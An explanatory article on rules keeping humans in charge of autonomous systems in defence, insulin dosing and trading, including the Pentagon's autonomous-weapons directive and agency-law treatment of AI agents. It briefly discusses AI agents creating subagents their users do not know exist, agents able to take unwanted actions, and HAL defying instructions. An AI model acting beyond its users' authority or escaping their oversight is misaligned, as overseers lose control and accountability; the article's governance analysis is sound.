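# Human judgement requirements for autonomous systems in defence, medicine and finance

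## What the rules govern and the terms they use

Human judgement requirements are rules that keep people in charge of machines that can act without them. Defence, medicine and finance all have such rules, and all three depend on machines that work too fast for a person to approve every step.

Warships are an old example. On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired toward the Red Sea, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the ship used its Phalanx gun, the innermost layer of its defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on Phalanx, the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, then check whether the target has been destroyed.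 Crews have little time to do this by hand. In The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said a captain has "about nine to 15 seconds" to decide on an incoming ballistic missile, which is faster than the missile Gravely faced. People are still responsible for how the gun is used. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

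SmartAdjust, made by Insulet, is software that runs on an insulin pump worn by a person with diabetes. Every five minutes it uses readings from a glucose sensor to calculate how much insulin will keep blood sugar near a chosen target, then raises, lowers or pauses delivery. It makes 288 of these calculations a day, many while the patient sleeps. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, which explains why the agency cleared the software for more patients, records that a patient needs a prescription and training, and can turn the automation off.

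A trading program can send thousands of orders to a stock exchange before anyone has read the first. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the broker whose connection to the exchange carries the orders must set up, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures that limit the financial damage the orders could do. The rule does not require anyone to approve each order.

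### Autonomous systems, decision support and the loop

An autonomous system, once started, chooses and carries out actions without further human input. Decision support is software that recommends an action, which a person then decides whether to take. US medical device law has an example of each. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers devices that calculate a drug dose and command a pump to deliver it. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* reproduces a neighbouring regulation, which covers devices that take in much the same glucose data but only recommend a change in insulin therapy.

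A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A system with a human on the loop is still autonomous, so a Phalanx naval gun in automatic operation is an autonomous system whether or not a sailor is ready to switch it off.

These phrases are not always legal terms. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version of the directive does not use the phrase either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, nonetheless matches the loop phrases to the directive's categories of weapon,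 and adds "human out of the loop" for full autonomy. Usage is looser still outside government. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, warned that people routinely conflate terms for autonomous weapons, which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

Much of that confusion comes from applying one label to a whole machine. Insulet's Omnipod 5, the pump system that runs SmartAdjust, does at least three things. It delivers background insulin autonomously. For meals, a separate calculator provides decision support. According to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces, it only suggests a dose to the patient. In manual mode, the pump only follows a schedule that the patient or a clinician has set.

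The difference matters when something goes wrong. Insulet enrolled 343 adults with type 2 diabetes in a 13-week trial of SmartAdjust, and one of them had an episode of severe low blood sugar. According to the FDA summary, the cause was a dose that the patient had requested manually and that was too large for the food eaten. SmartAdjust, the automated function, cut off insulin about an hour later, too late to prevent the episode. A report that "the pump" had overdosed someone would have led investigators to examine the wrong function. However, a single event in a trial with no comparison group cannot show which function is safer.

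The Pentagon's definitions are based on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service. Phalanx, which first went to sea in 1980, can therefore be an autonomous weapon even though a far more advanced program that only proposes targets is not. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends that anyone who calls a system autonomous specify which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice.

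CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* calls the Pentagon's definition "functional, not physical" and argues that it should therefore cover the software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones, as well as the drones themselves.

### Five points at which a rule can require judgement

The Congressional Research Service interprets human judgement over force, as the Pentagon directive uses the term, to mean broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used. It does not require manual control. A lawmaker therefore has to choose when the judgement should happen, and there are five main possibilities.

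1. Design and approval. Before anyone uses the system, officials decide whether it may enter use at all, and within what limits. The Pentagon directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". For insulin controllers, the FDA requires clinical data and a study showing that the intended users can operate the device safely.

2. Activation. Someone decides to start an approved system in a particular place and for a particular purpose. A commander does this with a weapon, a trading firm with an algorithm. In medicine the decision has two parts, since a clinician prescribes the controller and the patient turns it on.

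3. Each action. A person approves every shot, dose or order before it happens, which puts a human in the loop. The meal calculator works this way, because no insulin flows until the patient accepts or changes the suggested dose.

4. Supervision while running. A person on the loop watches and can step in. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Designers can also build in a point at which the machine stops or falls back. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must break off or get further input from its operator. SmartAdjust has a milder version: after 20 minutes without sensor data, it delivers no more than the background dose already programmed.

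5. Later review. Someone examines the action afterwards, either because the person affected contests it or because an investigator wants to know what happened. In Europe and Britain, a person whom software has refused a loan can often demand that a human look at the case again. Insulin controllers must keep a record of their commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections so that others can audit them.

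Most rules combine several of these. The choice involves a trade-off between time and knowledge. Officials who approve a weapon may have months to think, but they cannot know the exact circumstances in which it will fire. The sailor who watches it fire knows far more about them but has only seconds. There is barely time for a person to approve each action against a ballistic missile. A patient could approve each action of an insulin pump, but hardly anyone would tolerate 288 requests a day, and a tired patient might accept them all. Psychologists call the habit of deferring to a machine despite contrary evidence automation bias. Later review works much better for a refused loan than for a missile, because a lender can still grant the loan but nobody can call the missile back.

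Authority means the legal power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision. None of the five points determines who holds it. A system may have permission to act without having authority.

### Kinds of rule and how far they bind

The requirements come in documents that differ widely in legal force. Statutes rank highest. They are laws passed by a legislature, and they bind everyone they address. Regulations rank below statutes but are also binding law, and agencies write them under powers that a statute gives them. For example, the FDA's order on insulin controllers cites the sections of the US Code that authorise it. The order began with a request from Tandem Diabetes Care but now governs every device of the type. FDA (2026) records show that a newer Insulet controller, the Omnipod 6 algorithm, obtained clearance under it in June. A controller that does not meet the order's conditions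 falls by default into the strictest class of device, for which the maker needs full premarket approval.

Agency guidance explains how officials read a rule, but it is not binding in the way the rule is. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) opens by stating that its answers are staff views and "not rules, regulations, or statements" of the Commission, which has neither approved nor disapproved them. A careful broker will still follow the answers, because the SEC inspects brokers and brings cases against them.

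A military directive is an order inside a defence ministry, so Directive 3000.09 binds only the services, commands and agencies of the US Department of Defense. Some autonomous weapons require approval by top officials, called senior review, but the deputy secretary may waive it in cases of urgent military need. The Secretary of Defense has a statutory duty to notify Congress of such waivers, which the department cannot set aside. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the provision. The British counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, whose standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

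Committees of engineers and other specialists write technical standards, which are voluntary by themselves. They gain force when a rule or a regulator relies on them. The Pentagon directive makes Military Standard 882E, on system safety, compulsory for the weapons it covers. The link between standards and regulation is looser in medicine. The FDA's summary for SmartAdjust lists international standards on risk management and clinical investigations among its references, and a manufacturer that follows such standards can more easily show that its device is safe.

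The words "regulation" and "directive" have different meanings in the European Union. An EU regulation is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state, while an EU directive, unlike a Pentagon directive, instructs member states to pass their own laws.

The main US regulators are the Department of Defense for weapons, the FDA for medical devices and the SEC for securities trading. Their British counterparts are the Ministry of Defence, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and the Financial Conduct Authority. In the EU, national authorities do most of the enforcement. In defence, unlike in medicine and finance, the ministry that writes the rules also buys and uses the weapons.

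### Why the rules are under strain in 2026

Phalanx and SmartAdjust each have a narrow job, so the person who switches one on knows what kind of action will follow. An AI agent, by contrast, is a program that takes a goal and works through a long series of steps unaided. Someone who gives an agent a day's work cannot list its actions in advance, and approving them one by one would defeat the purpose of using it. Rules that rely on activation or on approval of each action therefore cover less than they used to, and human control depends more on design, supervision and later review.

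The pressure is easiest to see in defence. CSIS's paper estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, and concludes that only software can reduce that number. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The existing 2023 text requires rigorous testing of AI in weapons but leaves out systems that are not weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June, therefore went too far in describing the directive as not covering the use and testing of AI. In September, critics told a Washington hearing that human checking may not keep up with AI targeting, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

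The Pentagon is building a new command to fight with autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable issued two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The department does not appear to have published the updated directive by early December.

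## Who holds authority and who or what may act

A captain who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic lets it fire without further human approval. The captain still decides whether the gun should be on and must explain afterwards what it hit. In legal terms, the captain keeps authority and the gun has permission to act, which means it may carry out one kind of action within stated limits.

People often have both, so it is easy to treat them as one thing. They can come apart:

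| Who or what | Authority over the matter | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|
| A trader who chooses trades and places them | Yes, within the firm's rules | Yes |
| A trading program running within the firm's limits | No | Yes |
| A clerk who must click "approve" on each loan refusal and cannot change any of them | No | Only to click |

Authority can also exist without permission to act. A general may order an air strike but may not fly the aircraft.

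The clerk cannot block a refusal and so decides nothing. Formally, there is still a human in the loop, because no refusal goes out until the clerk clicks. A rule that requires only that a person approve each action would therefore treat the clerk and the trader alike.

### Command responsibility

Command is lawful authority over subordinates that comes with rank or assignment, according to NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Commanders delegate much of this authority, but *Commandership*, in Small Wars Journal, states the usual doctrine that they cannot delegate accountability. Soldiers use "authority" here to mean only the power to decide, not the duty to answer for decisions. When a colonel lets a lieutenant choose targets, the lieutenant answers for how she uses that power, and the colonel remains accountable too.

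Unlike a lieutenant, an autonomous weapon at the bottom of the chain of command cannot be tried by court martial. The duty to answer for what it does therefore rests with the last human in the chain, usually the person who activated it, and with that person's superiors.

"Command responsibility" also has a narrower meaning in international criminal law. A commander can be guilty of subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because a weapon cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to rely on the commander's own conduct, such as activating the weapon in a street full of civilians.

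Cherry (2021) concludes that the existing law of armed conflict, together with responsible state policy, gives sufficient command and control over lethal autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the technology matters less than the conditions under which commanders must take greater care. Both positions depend on commanders knowing how the weapon behaves. A captain given poor test data cannot exercise much care, however clear the duty, which is one reason some weapons also need senior review before they reach a ship.

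### Standing orders in medicine

Doctors also delegate in advance. A standing order is a written instruction that lets someone else, usually a nurse, treat any patient who meets certain criteria. An order for flu vaccination might list who qualifies, who must not have the vaccine, the dose and what to do about a bad reaction. The nurse can then vaccinate patients without calling the doctor.

The doctor makes the medical decision once, in an order covering a whole class of patients, and the nurse decides only whether a particular patient belongs to that class. The doctor is responsible for giving a sound order to someone competent, and the nurse is responsible for following it carefully. In the United States, state law determines which tasks a doctor may delegate and to whom.

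A prescription for an automated insulin pump is similar, since the clinician approves a kind of treatment and the software calculates each dose. A nurse who sees that a patient looks ill can stop and ring the doctor even if the order does not mention it, but software responds only to what its designers thought to measure. The people who write the limits for software therefore need to foresee and cover more situations than they would for a nurse.

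### Why a program is not an agent

Finance and commerce rely on agency law, which governs how one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of those rules. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has "actual authority" for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. Actual authority is close to permission to act, because the agent is carrying out the principal's business.

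The limits of an agent's authority need not be explicit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, since a reasonable person with the same instructions might have done the same.

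A program cannot be an agent in this sense because an agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. A company qualifies, but software does not. An agent must also consent to act under the principal's control, which software cannot do. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its reporter, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

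An employer may escape liability if a delivery driver takes the firm's van on a private errand and hits someone, because the driver was on what lawyers call a "frolic". According to DeMott, a malfunctioning program is never on a frolic, even if neither its designer nor its user expected what it did. The user of a program can therefore have fewer ways to escape liability than the employer of a person.

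*Machines Without Principals* questions whether the tool rule will hold for more capable machines. Its example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. Once HAL defies its instructions, the article suggests, it may be no one's agent, and courts may need another basis for liability. The challenge is fair, since DeMott was writing in 2006 about programs that kept to fixed constraints. But the tool rule is practical because it spares courts from deciding what a machine was trying to do and leaves the victim with someone to sue.

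### Contracts that no one reads

Legislatures dealt with a related problem when businesses began to trade by computer. A contract normally needs two parties who intend to make it, and it was unclear whose intention counted when two machines exchanged an order and a confirmation. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the official comments, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

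The Act thus places the human decision at deployment, because whoever puts the program to work agrees in advance to the contracts it makes. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts the rule in almost the same words. The drafters considered machines that learn. In their comments, they treat an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, but add that courts may read the definition differently if computers come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically".

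People who deal with these programs have some protection. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a website can cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the mistake, provided they act promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them. This gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen. A seller whose own program makes the mistake does not get this protection and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

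In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount, which the airline then refused to pay. In the case that followed, Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued in essence that it was not liable for information from "its agents, servants, or representatives". A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024. The tribunal's decisions do not set binding precedent, but this one is consistent with the tool rule.

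Private limits on an agent's authority are a weak defence, even when the agent is human. DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's record company told its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to each recital's revenue. The agent instead hired them for the usual guaranteed pay. The singers could not have known about the restriction, and the court held the company to the deal. By contrast, in a 2006 case a man bought scrap railway cars using an email address at a company's domain, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost, because an email address does not show that its user may commit the company to a purchase. If a firm gives an AI agent an email account and a secret spending limit, either case could be cited in a dispute over the agent's purchases.

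### One night in three settings

Suppose someone in each domain starts a system at 10 p.m., and it goes outside its limits at 3 a.m.

Officials in Washington approve a warship's gun for service. The captain then orders it into automatic mode for a set period and against threats from one direction, and within those limits the gun may fire by itself. If it begins tracking a friendly aircraft, the sailor on watch should stop it. If the sailor is too slow, investigators will examine the sailor's reaction, the captain's decision to use automatic mode and the tests behind the original approval.

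Once a clinician has prescribed an insulin pump for home use and the patient has chosen a glucose target and turned on the automated mode, the software is allowed to adjust the insulin by itself. The pump is designed to return to the background dose if it loses the sensor signal. A software fault that delivers too much insulin is more serious, because the patient may sleep through the alarm. A court would ask whether the clinician took reasonable care in prescribing and explaining the pump, and whether the manufacturer sold a defective product. It would be hard to blame the patient, who could have refused the treatment but had no means of finding the fault.

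In finance, a manager at a trading firm might approve a program, cap the size of its orders and let it choose prices and timing. If the program sends an order ten times too large to an overseas exchange, the broker's controls should block it. If they don't, the trade generally stands and the firm has to pay for the shares, whatever the manager intended. That obligation comes from exchange rules and the firm's contract with its broker, not from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which leaves out the part of US commercial law that covers investment securities.

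When one of these systems breaks its limits, authority stays with the people who held it. The cases differ mainly in who suffers, because the trading firm loses its own money, while the pilot of the friendly aircraft is harmed by a decision the pilot had no part in.

### The responsibility gap

The law can nearly always hold someone answerable, but some philosophers doubt that this person deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the traditional view that the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Machines that learn change their behaviour as they operate, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it, even in principle. Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility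 cannot close.

Robert Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* considers an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that the system could behave unexpectedly, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that none of them could fairly be held responsible. He believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

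The usual reply is that commanders are responsible because they decide to deploy the weapon. A man who releases a tiger in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but nobody thinks this excuses him. Similarly, a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable in a crowded city can weigh that fact, just as he would weigh the weapon's range, and leave it switched off.

This reply is convincing about legal liability. The law has never required people to foresee exactly what will go wrong. Employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Matthias went too far in saying that makers and operators of learning machines could not be liable. The reply is less convincing about moral blame. If a commander has good test results and follows the rules, but the weapon still kills civilians in a way nobody could have foreseen, it is hard to say what the commander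 did wrong. The same is true when the brakes fail on a well-maintained lorry. Anyone who thinks killing in war needs a stricter standard will still see a gap in moral responsibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people and technologies share tasks in modern systems, and that the more complex the system, the harder it is to say who is responsible. Hundreds of people may contribute to a weapon or a medical device, each making a small and defensible choice.

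### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person closest to an accident often gets the blame. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines several well-known accidents in automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

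An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it, and the valve was stuck open. The operators made serious mistakes while working with this misleading panel. The Uber case, in which a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, is a weaker example because investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she had failed to use some control that she did have. However, few people could spend hours watching a car that nearly always drives itself and do it well.

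A legal rule can create a gap between who is responsible and who or what acts, as it does in aviation. Software flies a modern airliner for most of its journey, yet US regulations make the pilots responsible throughout, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out. There are good reasons for the rule, since passengers need someone on board who is in charge, but it was simpler to write when pilots did most of the flying.

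Elish's argument is a reason for caution about closing the responsibility gap by adding a human reviewer. A clerk who can only click "approve" gives investigators someone to hold responsible but does not help the applicant. US Navy regulations already contain a partial remedy. *Responsibility and authority of commanders*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a commander's authority to be "commensurate with their responsibilities". Applied to reviewers, this rule would let an organisation hold them responsible only for decisions they had the power, time and information to change.

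### AI agents

Authority was easier to settle when a machine had only one function. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction sets a goal but does not specify which website to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of marketing are acceptable. The agent is capable of many actions that the user would not want it to take.

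Agency law expects a human agent whose instructions are unclear to work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, but an agent that keeps asking saves its user little work.

Delegation from one agent to another complicates authority further. Under the Restatement, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create further agents to help with a task. Kolt asks whether the new agents should report to the agent that created them or to the original user. If they report only to the agent that created them, the user may be legally responsible for the actions of programs the user does not know exist.

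Kolt thinks agency law is a useful guide to these problems but doubts that its usual solutions will work. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement all become harder when software acts very fast and for reasons that people cannot interpret. Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They agree that penalties will not discipline software as they might a human agent, who may have to pay for the deal personally, lose wages or face punitive damages for exceeding the limits. But they note that AI agents mostly act through APIs, the interfaces by which one program requests a service from another, and an API can refuse a request. Engineers can also make a program report to its user, with much less room to deviate than a human employee has.

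Which view is right depends largely on the kind of limit. A bank's API can enforce a $500 spending cap but not an instruction to avoid shady marketing, and in Kolt's example limits of the second kind matter most. For those, somebody still has to judge what the agent did.

The US government has begun to apply the distinction to military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update to Directive 3000.09, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so software cannot be part of it. The updated directive must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that respect that chain. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier with that ability could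 overrule a commander without military authority.

The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. This is narrower than the "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command" promised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The clause does not mention responsibility for a mistaken strike, which continues to rest on military law and the law of war. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that it must be possible to monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not specify who must monitor them.

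## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 contains the detailed American rules on who must approve, test and supervise an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and replaced that version on 25 January 2023 with the current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets standards for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. Some also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve a weapon before development and three must approve it again before it enters service.

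The directive does not ban any type of weapon. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, including non-kinetic (non-physical) force such as jamming. It excludes cyber operations, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Because it applies only to weapons, it also does not cover most software that only recommends targets.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

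An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop, meaning a person who can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the missile in its last seconds.

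A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of objects does not count, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. An operator who orders a drone to attack six tanks on a certain ridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the order is to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the drone selects which tanks to hit.

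"Fire and forget" missiles are harder to classify. The operator picks a target and launches the missile. Its seeker later switches on and searches for a target, and it may find the wrong ship. The directive treats the missile as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. It would be hard to call the missile semi-autonomous if a crew fired it at a patch of sea where enemy ships might be.

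Classification thus depends partly on how people use a weapon, so a service could buy a missile as semi-autonomous and then use it as an autonomous one. To prevent this, the directive requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations around the world, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior review unless the weapon has passed that review.

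### Standards for every weapon

The directive's basic standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to the design of every weapon it covers. Most of its other standards support this one. A commander who decides to launch a weapon can exercise judgement only if the weapon behaves as expected, and an operator can intervene only if the controls show what the weapon is doing.

The controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. They must also give feedback on the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them.

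Before a weapon enters service, engineers must verify that its hardware and software meet the specification and validate that they suit their purpose. Testers then try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when the parts work together. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

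If engineers later change the software, they must identify any new "operating states" (conditions the system can be in, such as searching or tracking) and check that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can require extra tests of each new state. If a change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again.

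The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement and to use the weapon within the law of war. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

These standards allow for some unintended engagements, which the Department of Defense defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The aim is to reduce them "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no figures for them.

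The standards also do not require a person to approve each strike. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service. In her example, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". Under the directive, people therefore exercise most of their judgement when designing and activating the weapon.

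### Which weapons need senior review

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed weapon needs senior review. It comes down to four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior approval already cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, or a base with people on it, by hitting incoming materiel? Materiel means equipment as opposed to people. The attack must also be either time-critical or a saturation attack, which sends more weapons at once than a crew could handle.
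3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels against materiel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against materiel?

Four uses are exempt from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised defence of places and platforms with people on them, supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal effects on equipment. Weapons for these uses go through the ordinary process for buying military equipment. Any other autonomous weapon needs senior review.

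An exempt weapon must still meet the standards for design, testing and training, and lawyers must review its legality. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require officials to document why the weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding.

The weak point is that the service that wants the weapon decides whether to submit it for review. A working group of officials from across the department can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if asked. A service that misreads the definitions, or interprets them loosely, could classify a weapon as exempt without any of the senior officials seeing it.

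### What the officials check

Three officials must review and approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. The same officials must do so again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

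Formal development starts fairly late, which on a major programme means at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering a product. Engineers may have spent years on prototypes by then. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is officially still a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the later review by calling the weapon an experiment.

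| Subject | Before development, officials verify that | Before fielding, officials verify that |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask its operator | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to them | No separate item |
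| Safety and security | The design reduces the likelihood and consequences of failure | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and enemy action, and show that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and the controls are easy to understand |
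| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

Reviewers look mostly at plans in the early review and at evidence in the later one. Both reviews are needed because some faults are easy to fix only while the system is still being designed. For example, if a drone has no way to receive a message after launch, training will not enable its operator to call it back.

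### Modified weapons and urgent need

Approval covers a weapon only within the scope the officials considered. A modified version needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or possible enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. A service that adds an autonomous mode to an older weapon also needs approval, unless the new use is exempt.

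The directive does not define "substantially", so it is unclear when an updated AI weapon needs another senior review. Engineers are supposed to be able to reprogram such a weapon quickly, for example if the enemy repaints its vehicles. Each update changes the algorithm slightly. If every update needed senior review, the weapon would soon be out of date, but many small updates could together produce a weapon quite unlike the one officials approved. Monitoring and repeat testing are meant to catch this, but they depend on someone noticing that the changes have added up.

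Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the two required approvals for urgent military need. The waiver does not remove the general design standard, the separate requirement for a legal review or the operator's duty to follow the law of war.

### Two weapons on the flow chart

A naval gun like Phalanx is autonomous in automatic mode because it selects its own targets, though a sailor can stop it. It does not need senior review because it is defending a crewed ship, its target is materiel (an incoming missile), and the crew has only seconds to react.

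The gun would lose the exemption if the Navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it, because it would no longer be operator-supervised. It would also no longer be exempt if a captain used automatic mode to attack vehicles on shore, because that is not local defence. If the Navy put the gun on an uncrewed ship, it could still be exempt under the third question, provided an operator supervised it from elsewhere.

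A speedboat full of armed men is less clear, because the boat is materiel but the men are not. The directive takes its meaning of "materiel" from a military dictionary and does not discuss this case. Its glossary does not define "local defense" either. A U.S. Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would define both terms. Its definition of materiel targets includes military vessels and excludes individuals, so an enemy navy's crewed boat would probably count. Local defence would mean protecting a defined area or a valuable asset for a defined period.

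The other example is an attack drone that searches a ten-kilometre square of countryside for one model of enemy tank. The operator chooses the square and the model but not a particular tank. A model is not a specific target group, so the drone is autonomous. It attacks rather than defends, and it carries explosives, so none of the exemptions from senior review applies. If a video link let the operator call off an attack, the drone would be operator-supervised, but it would still need senior review because the exemptions for supervised weapons that use lethal force cover only defence.

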